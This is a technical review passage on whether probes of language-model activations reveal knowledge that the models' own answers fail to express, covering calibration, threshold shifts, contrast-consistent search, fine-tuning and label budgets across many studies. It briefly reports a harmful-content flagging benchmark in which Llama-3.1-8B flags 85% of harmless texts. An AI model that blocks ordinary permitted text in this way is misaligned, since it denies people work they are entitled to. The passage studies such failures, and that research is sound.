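A more serious objection is that fine-tuning may change what the model represents. The probe was applied to the original GPT2-XL, not the fine-tuned network. The fine-tuned network may have learned to recognise true answers from the examples, in which case its success wouldn't be evidence of what the original network had stored. It may instead have learned to express facts that were already in the original network, as someone who believes in unexpressed knowledge would predict. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

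Researchers can at least check whether fine-tuning has moved the representation. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes on the unmodified model, using 1,600 true and false statements, and keeps only the layers where the training AUC is at least 0.95. It then applies the same frozen probes to the activations of each fine-tuned version. If a frozen probe still works, the old direction for truth has survived fine-tuning. If it fails, the information may have moved rather than vanished, so researchers also need to train a new one. With GPT2-XL, using both probes would help show whether fine-tuning improved the representation or mainly connected it to the output.

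In the equal-training test, fine-tuning made the model's answers on SciQ and CREAK at least as accurate as the probe's. The trained probe's earlier lead over the model without fine-tuning therefore doesn't measure how much information in the activations the model is unable to express. The probe also learned from labels, so its accuracy is open to the same doubt as the fine-tuned model's.

Fine-tuning doesn't always outperform probes. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports that supervised probes on Google's Gemma 2 models beat full fine-tuning with the same number of examples, at every model size, on judgements of text quality and common sense. They also beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added weights. On text quality, even probes trained without labels did far better than the fine-tuned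 models. The fine-tuned models had learned from human ratings that those probes never saw, so their worse judgements may mean that the training went badly. The result does show that the accuracy reached with a single fine-tuning recipe is a lower bound on what a model's output can achieve. The same caution would apply to Liu and colleagues' result if their fine-tuned model had lost.

### When better calibration can raise accuracy

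Liu and colleagues conclude that, in many cases, probes do better because they are better calibrated on uncertain answers, rather than because they are confidently right more often. This usefully describes where the probe gains, but calibration can improve without any change in the answers, as in the invented example of eight statements.

*Truthfulness in Large Language Models* (Liu, 2023), an MIT thesis, reports that a probe on the last layer improves accuracy by reducing confidence in incorrect answers. With two options, the reduction corrects an answer only if the wrong option's probability falls below 50%. If the model gives the wrong option 55%, a reduction of ten points is enough, so small corrections near 50% can add up to a large gain in accuracy.

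The probe can make such corrections only by moving the threshold for all the questions, which is recentring, or by picking out the questions the model gets wrong, which requires a better ranking.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of models that decide whether to flag text as harmful, provides a clear example. It measures calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy:

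$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence is off by ten points on average. For each of six open models, one fitted temperature reduced the ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its old value on items that had played no part in the fitting. Not one verdict changed.

One of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 53.6% of the time on a nearly even mix of harmful and harmless texts. It flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones. Dividing its logits by the best-fitting temperature, 9.0, makes it far less confident, but it still flags the same harmless texts. Across models, better calibration does not always mean higher accuracy. Gemma-2-9B had a worse ECE than OLMo-2-7B (0.168 against 0.127) but a higher accuracy (82.7% against 67.8%).

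Varying the temperature from one question to the next wouldn't help either. Mattei and Loureiro mention methods in which a neural network sets the temperature for each input, but as long as every temperature is positive, the option with the highest logit still has the highest probability.

A procedure called calibration can change accuracy in two common ways. The first is by adjusting the options separately, which includes recentring. This can correct a misplaced threshold, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that the more flexible adjustments have many parameters and can lower accuracy when there are few labelled examples. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave numerical scores to translations and to corrected sentences. Reshaping the distribution of these scores helped the models that were already fairly accurate a little, and tended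 to make the weaker ones worse.

The second is to calibrate probabilities before combining them. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer and a probe assigns it 20%. The average is 58%, so the combination is wrong. If we first divide the model's logit margin by four, its 95% becomes 68%, the average falls to 44%, and the combination is right, although the model alone would still be wrong. Temperature scaling can therefore improve a mixture of query and probe like the one Liu and colleagues tried.

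For GPT-J on CREAK, therefore, no temperature could have raised the query's accuracy from 50.4% towards the probe's 71.0%, but a different threshold might have. AUCs for the query and the probe would show whether the query already ranked true claims above false ones. Without them, the 20.6-point gap could come from the threshold, from what the probe learned from its labels, or from information that the query lacked.

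### A forecasting model that ranks as well as its probe

The more recent *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports ranking and calibration separately. It studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about future events. The model receives a question, usually with a few news articles, and generates written reasoning, an answer, and a probability that the answer is correct. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the answer would turn out right. They tested the probe and the model's stated probabilities on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions.

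| | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.093 |

The probe and direct questions rank right answers above wrong ones equally well, but the probe is much better calibrated. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 75% were right 44% of the time. Stated confidence below 50% was nearly accurate.

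The AUCs reported by Sarfati and colleagues suggest that this model's stated confidence already separates right from wrong answers as well as the probe does, but is on the wrong scale. That is a more modest conclusion than theirs, which is that "overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The probe learned the correct scale from labelled forecasts on a training set of about 52,000 questions, while Sarfati and colleagues left the stated confidence uncorrected. A table that replaced 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would remove much of the error without using any activations. Scaling by a single temperature couldn't make the second change, because it never moves a probability across 50%. Neither correction would change the forecasts themselves, about 37% of which were right.

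The tie in AUC is more striking because the probe had some advantages. It uses products of activations, which makes it more flexible than an ordinary linear probe. Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes for every combination of 36 layers, three designs and seven points in the reasoning, and scored all 756 on the same test set. The equal AUCs give no sign that the activations contain more usable information than the stated confidence, though the two could still rank the forecasts differently.

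That result doesn't hold for every model. On GLM-4.5-Air, which had no training on these forecasting questions, a probe reached an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. After Sarfati and colleagues removed forecasts whose reasoning already contained a probability, the probe was still ahead by 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's lead after a similar check was 0.055, with an interval that included zero. The probes for both models were trained on 11,835 labelled forecasts.

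Of the three models, only Eternis-Forecaster has no ranking gap, and it was trained to forecast on the same questions as its probe. That fits Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which training the model removed most of the probe's advantage. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training GLM-4.5-Air on its own forecasts would show whether its stated confidence could also close the gap with its probe.

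Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the rival measures in a test on competition mathematics. In a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence well, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked better, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best output readout. In Qwen3-8B without that training, the probe did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270 for recalibrated token probabilities. Recalibration can remove a calibration gap, but it doesn't always carry over to harder problems, and it leaves differences in ranking largely unchanged.

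### Word meaning, where fine-tuning left a gap

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found a gap that fine-tuning reduced but did not close (*Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?*, 2024). One of their tests, WiC, is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing scores 50%. They compared T5-large, an older Google model, with Flan-T5-large, a version that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, using a mixture of tasks that included WiC.

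| WiC accuracy | Query | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Flan-T5-large | 59% | 68% | 9 points |

This is evidence against the idea that a model's answers will match a probe after some training on the task. A new probe on the fine-tuned model gained three points, while the query gained nine. This bears on the objection that fine-tuning changes the representation. As far as these probes can detect, fine-tuning improved the model's answers more than it improved the information in its activations.

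However, this test did not equalise training. The probe was trained only on WiC, whereas Flan-T5 was trained on WiC among many other tasks, and Zhao and colleagues didn't match the number of examples. They also made the task easier for the probe by giving it the target word's activations in each sentence, averaged over the word's tokens, and the absolute difference between the two averages. When queried, the model had to identify the target words and compare them using only the wording of the question. Zhao and colleagues did favour the query in one respect, by trying several prompts and reporting the best result.

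Their largest gaps have a simpler cause. In a test of whether a word names a person, a place, an organisation or something else, BERT-base, another older Google model, scored 14 when queried and 96 when probed on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms. The query allowed only four types of name, while the probe had a fifth class, presumably for words that are not names. Most words in ordinary text are not names, so a query without that option must mislabel most words. When queried, BERT-base found 100% of the names, but only 7% of the words it labelled as names were names.

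Zhao and colleagues write that fine-tuning or calibration improves accuracy somewhat, but not to the probe's level. Their results support this for fine-tuning on WiC. For calibration, they plot confidence against accuracy and find that the probes are better calibrated, but they don't report accuracy after recalibrating the queries. A new threshold might have raised the 50% and 59% accuracies. Fine-tuning T5-large on the probe's own WiC examples would show how much of the remaining nine-point gap comes from unequal training.

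## Giving both methods the same labels, or none

Researchers can compare a probe and a model's answers on equal terms by taking the labels away from the probe or giving the same labels to the output. A few months before Li and colleagues reported their 40-point gap, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) took the first approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find what a model knows without relying on human labels, which may be wrong or unavailable.

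### A probe trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. The researcher writes each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's hidden state for each version. The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word, so the researcher removes its effect by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

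A linear probe then turns the two states into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training looks for weights that minimise the average over all questions of

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 50% to everything would therefore have zero consistency loss. The second term, the confidence loss, penalizes that solution by 0.25 per question. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's final answer averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which here gives "yes" a probability of 85%.

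The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", since outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.2. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on each test set and kept the higher figure. This uses the test labels, though only to choose between two options. With 400 test questions, it would raise the expected score of a randomly guessing probe from 50% to about 52%. It matters more for a probe that tracks something related to the answer, because one that is wrong 65% of the time scores 65%.

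Burns and colleagues averaged their results over five models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and BoolQ.

| Method | Accuracy | What it uses besides the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | 62.8% | nothing |
| Recentred zero-shot answers | 67.2% | the fact that each answer is right half the time |
| CCS | 71.2% | the choice of sign |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | labels for the training questions, 600 in most datasets |

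The second row shows calibrated zero-shot, which sets the threshold at the median logit margin, as in the example of eight statements. The rule suits these datasets because Burns and colleagues had balanced them.

A study that compared only the first and last rows would report a probe-output gap of 20.9 points. Recentring the answers reduces the gap by 4.4 points. CCS scores 4.0 points higher than the recentred answers, and this is the only part of the gap where both the probe and the output use almost no labels. The remaining 12.5 points appear only when the probe gets labels. They may reflect information that CCS did not find, or patterns in each dataset that the supervised probe learned from its training questions.

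The 4.0-point average also depends heavily on one model. CCS beat the recentred answers by 12.7 points on Google's T5, but by an average of 1.9 points on the other four models. On one of those four, RoBERTa, it did 2.2 points worse. Burns and colleagues excluded a sixth model, T0, from the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's recentred answers were 90.5% accurate, the same as a supervised probe, while CCS reached 77.6%. As with the fine-tuned GPT2-XL, the probe had no clear lead over the answers of a model trained on the task.

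The best evidence for unexpressed information comes from a test in which Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's recentred answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the output of the encoder, which reads the prompt, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, which writes the answer. Training labels can't explain the difference, because neither method had any. Information that a linear probe could use was apparently present in the encoder and harder to extract by the end of the network. It is less clear that the model was imitating falsehoods. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused the model.

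### Whether the direction is about truth

The main objection to CCS is that many features besides truth minimize its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, a probe has zero loss if it outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe on real activations would learn such a property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

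In one of them, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and asked whether each was positive or negative. After each review they inserted a sentence saying, at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative. CCS predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. So did two standard methods, one that looks for the main axis of variation and one that looks for clusters.

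Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the word attributed to Alice, rather than represent her beliefs. The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, which arguably makes her opinion the right way to continue the text. That justification doesn't apply to another version, in which they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many runs of CCS sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word.

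A supervised probe still worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews, but CCS had no way to select it. Labels therefore specify which question a probe should answer and also help it answer accurately. A probe without labels loses both benefits, whereas the wording of the prompt still specifies the task for the model. So a low CCS score is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

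The problem persists in newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B political claims with two labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Most methods did well when prompted for leaning and badly when prompted for accuracy, because they picked up the leaning in both cases. Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods with training sets of almost entirely correct examples, and on questions with no objective answer. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

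Most of CCS's performance seems to come from pairing the statements and subtracting the averages, rather than from the consistency loss. When Burns and colleagues replaced the loss with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the paired states differ most, average accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 70.1%.

### Giving 400 labels to each method

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, August 2026) takes the second approach and gives the output the probe's labels. The audit tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters on technical drawings, each a text file that lists lines, circles and other elements with their coordinates and sizes. The task is to say how two elements are related, using seven labels for relations such as parallel, tangent or concentric, and an eighth for pairs with no recorded relation.

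Liang and colleagues use two matched measures for this task. (A third, P2, concerns whole drawings and has no counterpart in the model's answers.)

- **P1** is the score of a linear probe. The researcher averages the hidden states over each element's tokens, joins the two averages into one list of numbers, and trains the probe to predict one of the eight labels.
- **P3** is the score of the model's own zero-shot answers. The prompt contains the drawing and ends with an unfinished line of the form "Constraint(Ei,Ej) =". The answer is the label whose first token gets the highest score.

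Both measures use the same 2,000 held-out pairs, with 250 for each label. P1 ranged from 0.683 to 0.725 across the eight models, and P3 from 0.028 to 0.344.

These figures are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 score over the eight labels, so a model that never uses some of them scores much lower. Mistral-7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was 12.5%, the same as guessing, but its macro-F1 was only 0.028. Qwen2.5-7B had a macro-F1 of 0.257 and was right about 35% of the time. Part of the gap in macro-F1 therefore comes from a preference for certain labels, which is weak evidence of whether the model can tell the relations apart.

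The probe also had far more labels than the model, with up to about 90,000 training pairs. Liang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on three of the models, with 50 labelled pairs per relation, or 400 in all. The table's two left columns use no labelled pairs, and the three right columns use the same 400.

| Macro-F1 | Zero-shot answer | Content-free calibration | Boosted trees, no model | Frozen probe | LoRA |
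|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.089 | 0.259 | 0.484 | 0.611 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.265 | 0.475 | 0.627 | 0.680 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.239 | 0.475 | 0.624 | 0.699 |

When both methods get the same labels, the gap reverses. Fine-tuning with LoRA made the models' answers more accurate than the probe by 0.026 to 0.075. The probe's score fell by about 0.08 to 0.09 when it had 400 labels instead of the full training set.

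Both methods may also have learned from the labels how the files record relations. Two lines can be both parallel and equal in length, and a pair can look parallel even when the file records no relation between them. A model given no examples could read the geometry correctly and still choose a label that the file doesn't contain.

### Why content-free calibration closes only part of the gap

The second column of the table uses a method from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. It estimates how much a model favours each answer by giving it a prompt with nothing to judge. In their example, GPT-3 had to label film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced the review with "N/A", it still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The correction divides the probability $p_k$ of each label $k$ by its probability on the content-free prompt:

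$$q_k \propto \frac{p_k}{p_k^{\text{cf}}}.$$

Suppose the model gives a real review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". This moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. The method is therefore a form of recentring, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish it from statistical calibration.

In the geometry audit, Liang and colleagues averaged over ten content-free prompts. OLMo-3-7B gave "NoConstraint" 47.7% on these prompts, almost four times an equal share. The correction improved all eight models' scores, but they remained 0.345 to 0.562 below those of their probes.

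The correction adds a constant to each label's logit. Each label has its own constant, which is the same for every pair of elements. This can stop a model from answering "Coincident" to everything. But if the model's margin for "parallel" over "perpendicular" is larger on a perpendicular pair than on a parallel one, the correction cannot get both right, because it shifts both margins by the same amount. The model would have to give the parallel pair the larger margin.

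The constants may also be wrong, because a model's preference can change once the prompt contains a drawing. Llama-3.1-8B slightly favoured "Coincident" on the content-free prompts. On real pairs, it correctly labelled 80% of those with no relation but only 24% of the coincident ones, which suggests that it favoured "NoConstraint" there. Fitting the eight constants to the 400 labelled pairs would give a better estimate of how much of the gap comes from label preference.

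Liang and colleagues also put four worked examples in the prompt of Qwen2.5-3B, which raised its score from 0.089 to 0.138. Four examples can't cover all eight labels, so this result is little evidence of how well the model could answer with 400.

### What the LoRA result leaves open

Liang and colleagues say explicitly that LoRA's success doesn't show that only the output mapping was missing. They applied LoRA to all the linear layers in each network, so fine-tuning may have changed the representation too, as with GPT2-XL. The models may therefore not have worked out the relations before fine-tuning.

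Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Here they received only the geometric measurements of the two elements. With 400 labels they reached at most 0.484, so the fine-tuned models can't have learned the whole task from those labels alone. Something from pretraining helped, but it could have been a good representation of coordinates, from which the relations are easy to learn, rather than a ready-made representation of the relations.

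A stricter test would leave the network unchanged and train only a new mapping from its final hidden state to the eight labels. If that matched LoRA's accuracy, the output mapping would be the likely problem.

With the full training set, the trees reached 0.697, about as high as the probes. The visible numbers already contained the information, as they must for a question about geometry, but the pretrained networks had made it easier to extract.

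### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise definition of "easier to extract". Its opening example is an encrypted message. In ordinary information theory, the encrypted text contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a real observer without the key learns almost nothing about those plans from the encrypted text.

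Their definition therefore names the observer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that predictor $f$ gives to label $y$ after seeing $x$. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best predictor in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[x](y)\bigr].$$

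Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with a predictor that sees nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If half the answers are "yes", a predictor with no input has a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear classifier always gives the right answer a probability of 90%, its loss is $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits. The usable information is the difference, about 0.85 bits.

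Computation can add usable information, as decryption does, even though it can't add information in the ordinary sense. In the geometry audit, a linear classifier reached an F1 score of 0.372 on the raw measurements, 0.531 on the activations of an untrained network with Llama's architecture, and 0.717 on those of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Llama computes features from which a weighted sum can identify the relation, without adding any facts about the drawing.

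This also explains the problem with comparing a probe with zero-shot answers. The probe is the best predictor that training could find in a large set, whereas zero-shot answers come from a single fixed predictor. In principle, a larger set can never extract less information, so the probe starts with an advantage that has nothing to do with what the model fails to express. Recentring enlarges the set available for answers by allowing a constant for each label, and LoRA enlarges it much further.

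### Scores as curves over label budgets

The definition assumes that the observer finds the best predictor in the set, which in practice takes labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of an estimate from $N$ examples, which is larger for more flexible sets of predictors. For typical sets, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. A probe's score thus depends on the activations, the type of probe and the number of labels. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) therefore plots a predictor's loss against the size of its training set, and treats a score at one size as a single point on that curve.

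A probe's score at a single number of labels can be very misleading. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes with between 32 and a million labels on pairs of factual statements that differ only in the answer, such as which military service a person belonged to. They fitted a formula to the results for a probe that reads every layer and token in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an AUC of about 0.60 with 400 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million. To get halfway from guessing to its best AUC, the probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest.

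A useful comparison would therefore plot every method over the same range of budgets. This table shows **invented accuracies** for a yes/no task where guessing scores 50%.

| Labels used | 0 | 20 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, recentred or fine-tuned with the labels | 62% | 71% | 74% | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Frozen linear probe | 50% | 60% | 72% | 82% | 85% | 86% |
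| Text-only classifier | 50% | 51% | 55% | 63% | 75% | 84% |

The usual comparison gives the probe 5,000 labels and the output none, which produces a gap of 23 points. When both get 5,000 labels, the output is ahead by one point. The probe leads by four points at 500 labels and trails by two at 100, so a researcher who tested only one budget could find either method ahead. The text-only classifier almost catches up at 50,000 labels, so a high probe score there would be weak evidence of what the model contributes.

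Parts of real curves look similar. In the geometry audit, the probe on Llama led the boosted trees by 0.152 with 400 labels and by 0.020 with the full training set. On another set of tasks, *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on 512 labels was 87.21% accurate, about the same as a zero-shot method that used no labels on the same network (87.44%).

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured how a simple classifier's AUC on TruthfulQA changes with the number of labels. The classifier compares a hidden state from the small model GPT-2 with the average states for correct and incorrect answers. Its AUC was 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Cho and colleagues say that 25 labels recover 90% of the full-data AUC. But guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5, so 25 labels recover only a little over 70% of the full-data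 improvement over guessing.

Such curves are fair only if the budget counts every label that affected the score, including those used to choose a layer, a threshold, a prompt or the sign of a CCS direction. *Conditional probing* (2021) provides a way to test, at each budget, whether the activations add anything to the output. It trains one classifier on a baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the activations, then compares their losses. If the baseline is the model's answer logits, both classifiers can learn the task and the threshold from the same labels, so any reliable improvement has to come from the activations.

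## A model that always says yes: a correct ranking behind a misplaced threshold

In the invented example of eight statements, the model answered "true" every time even though its logit margins ranked the statements perfectly. Villuri and colleagues found a real model that comes fairly close to this. They scored a probe, the logit margin and the answer on the same items, which shows where information is lost between the hidden state and the answer.

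### 1,200 conclusions and one answer

The items are logical arguments from the corpus of *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), which contains the same chains of inference written out for many topics, such as weather, education and sports. Villuri and colleagues used 30 logical structures in 20 topics each, which gave 600 sets of premises. They paired each set with one conclusion that follows and one that doesn't. The two conclusions differ by a single change. In 527 of the 600 pairs, this change turns the conclusion into its opposite, and in the rest it swaps names or parts of the sentence.

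The prompt lists the premises, gives one conclusion, and asks for a one-word verdict, YES or NO. Villuri and colleagues chose this closed format because when models write their own conclusions, features of the visible text can predict errors as well as a probe does.

Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter relative of Qwen3-8B, answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to 503 further false conclusions that Villuri and colleagues had generated by fixed rules, and reversing the order of the options changed nothing. Negating the question, which makes NO the right answer for a valid conclusion, produced 40 NO answers, but 32 of them were for invalid conclusions. The model apparently responded to the conclusion and ignored the negation.

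Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on every structure. Layer 18 did best on the training structures each time. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%, which is 39.8 points higher than the accuracy of the model's answers.

Testing on unseen structures prevents the probe from recognising a familiar argument, but the probe can still learn what false conclusions tend to look like. Villuri and colleagues checked this by removing the premises from the model's input. A probe on the hidden states still reached an AUC of 0.817, and 0.933 when the false conclusion was a negation. Many of these conclusions are evidently implausible on their own. The premises mattered much more when the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, where the AUC was 0.592 without premises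 and 0.915 with them. The model does seem to work out something about whether a conclusion follows, but 0.964 overstates how well.

### An offset of 4.6 standard deviations

The logit margin of YES over NO has an AUC of 0.887, without any training. But all 1,200 margins are above zero, so the model always answers YES. Their average is 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

The best threshold was 2.93. If the average margin is close to that, as one would expect when half the conclusions are valid, the standard deviation is about 0.63. An average item then gets a 95% probability of YES (counting only YES and NO). An item one standard deviation lower gets 91%, and one standard deviation higher gets 97%. The model's output distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions, but only through differences of this size, which are too small to change the answer.

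Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the 30th, as they had with the probe. The threshold accounts for most of the gap.

| Qwen3-0.6B | AUC | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.500 | 50.0% | |
| Margin with one fitted threshold | 0.887 | 81.0% | 31.0 points |
| Probe | 0.964 | 89.8% | 8.8 points |

A better threshold would not recover the last 8.8 points. Under the normal model from the TruthfulQA conversion, where $d$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations,

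$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi(d/2).$$

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses the first formula for the same purpose. For the margin, an AUC of 0.887 gives $d \approx 1.71$ and a predicted best accuracy of 80%. For the probe, an AUC of 0.964 gives $d \approx 2.54$ and 90%. Both predictions are within a point of the measured accuracies. The fitted threshold is therefore close to the best possible for the margin, and the remaining 8.8 points reflect the probe's better ranking.

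Some of the 8.8 points may reflect what the probe learned from its labels rather than knowledge that the model fails to express. The probe and the threshold used the same 1,160 labelled items in each round, but the threshold is a single number, while the probe has 1,024 weights and a constant. The probe could therefore learn that false conclusions in this test are usually reversals of true ones. Villuri and colleagues held out whole structures but not whole types of change, so the probe had seen reversals in training, whereas the model had only the wording of the question. Training the probe without reversals and testing it on them would show how much this matters. It would also be useful to train a classifier on the same labels using the logits of many tokens instead of two.

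### Other ways to move the threshold

The 31 points don't depend on labels for individual items. Villuri and colleagues also set the threshold at the median margin, which uses only the fact that half the conclusions are valid, and again got 81.0%. *RBCorr* (2026) similarly adjusts the log-probabilities of the answer options until their averages are equal. Both methods require knowing how often each answer is correct. If 90% of the conclusions were valid, a threshold at the median would still produce NO for half of them, and at least 40% of the answers would be wrong.

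Content-free calibration needs neither labels nor that share, since it estimates the model's bias from a prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A". Here it raised accuracy only to 55.9%, and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. Under the normal model, a threshold about 1.5 standard deviations off centre would give 55.9% accuracy. So the correction may have removed two thirds of the original offset and still gained only 6 of the 31 points.

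*Batch Calibration* (2023) suggests why placeholders fail on this kind of task. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, replacing both with "N/A" gives the model two identical texts. A text follows from itself, so the placeholder prompt has a correct answer, YES. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced the method, had mentioned designing the placeholder for the task as another option. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset in their test depends on real content, which a placeholder can't reproduce.

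Putting four worked examples in the prompt did much better. Villuri and colleagues took the examples from two of the structures, tested the model on the other 28, and compared each item's margin with and without them.

| 1,120 items | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations from zero | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
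| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples moved the margins almost exactly to the centre and left their AUC nearly unchanged. Accuracy rose to about the level that the fitted threshold had reached. The examples also changed the order of some items, since the rank correlation between the two sets of margins is 0.79, but on average the ranking improved only slightly. Someone who saw only the accuracies might think the examples had taught the model some logic.

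Worked examples can sometimes improve the ranking as well as move the threshold. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models to tell human-written German texts from AI-generated ones. Sixteen labelled examples reliably improved the ranking of short chat messages in 8 of 11 combinations of model and prompt format, while two examples hardly helped. A model that already relies on the right property may need examples only to set its threshold. Here, the models often associated the wrong properties with AI, and examples could partly correct that.

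### How the prompt sets the offset

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) distinguishes three things that a yes/no answer combines: the verdict, a preference for the word itself, and a preference for the option printed first. Villuri and colleagues varied the question wording, answer labels and option order for five models, which gave 120 configurations. Across the 90 configurations whose labels were words with a suitable meaning, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy was no better than guessing once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, even when the margins ranked the items well.

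Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If the margins are roughly normal, a threshold two standard deviations from their average puts 98% of them on the same side, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer scores about 50% on balanced items. The prompts' small effect on the ranking is more informative. For each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much across prompts as the margin's AUC did.

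A threshold fitted to one prompt therefore does not always work well for another. When Villuri and colleagues applied such a threshold to a different wording, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two prompts had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

### What the final state limits, and what reasoning adds

The inequality that Ravulapalli and Chadha used, which runs from hidden state to logits to answer, takes a simple form in a forced choice between two tokens. Let $h$ be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, and $u$ the difference between the output weights for YES and NO. The margin and the answer are then

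$$m = u \cdot h, \qquad A = \begin{cases}\text{YES} & \text{if } m > 0\\ \text{NO} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

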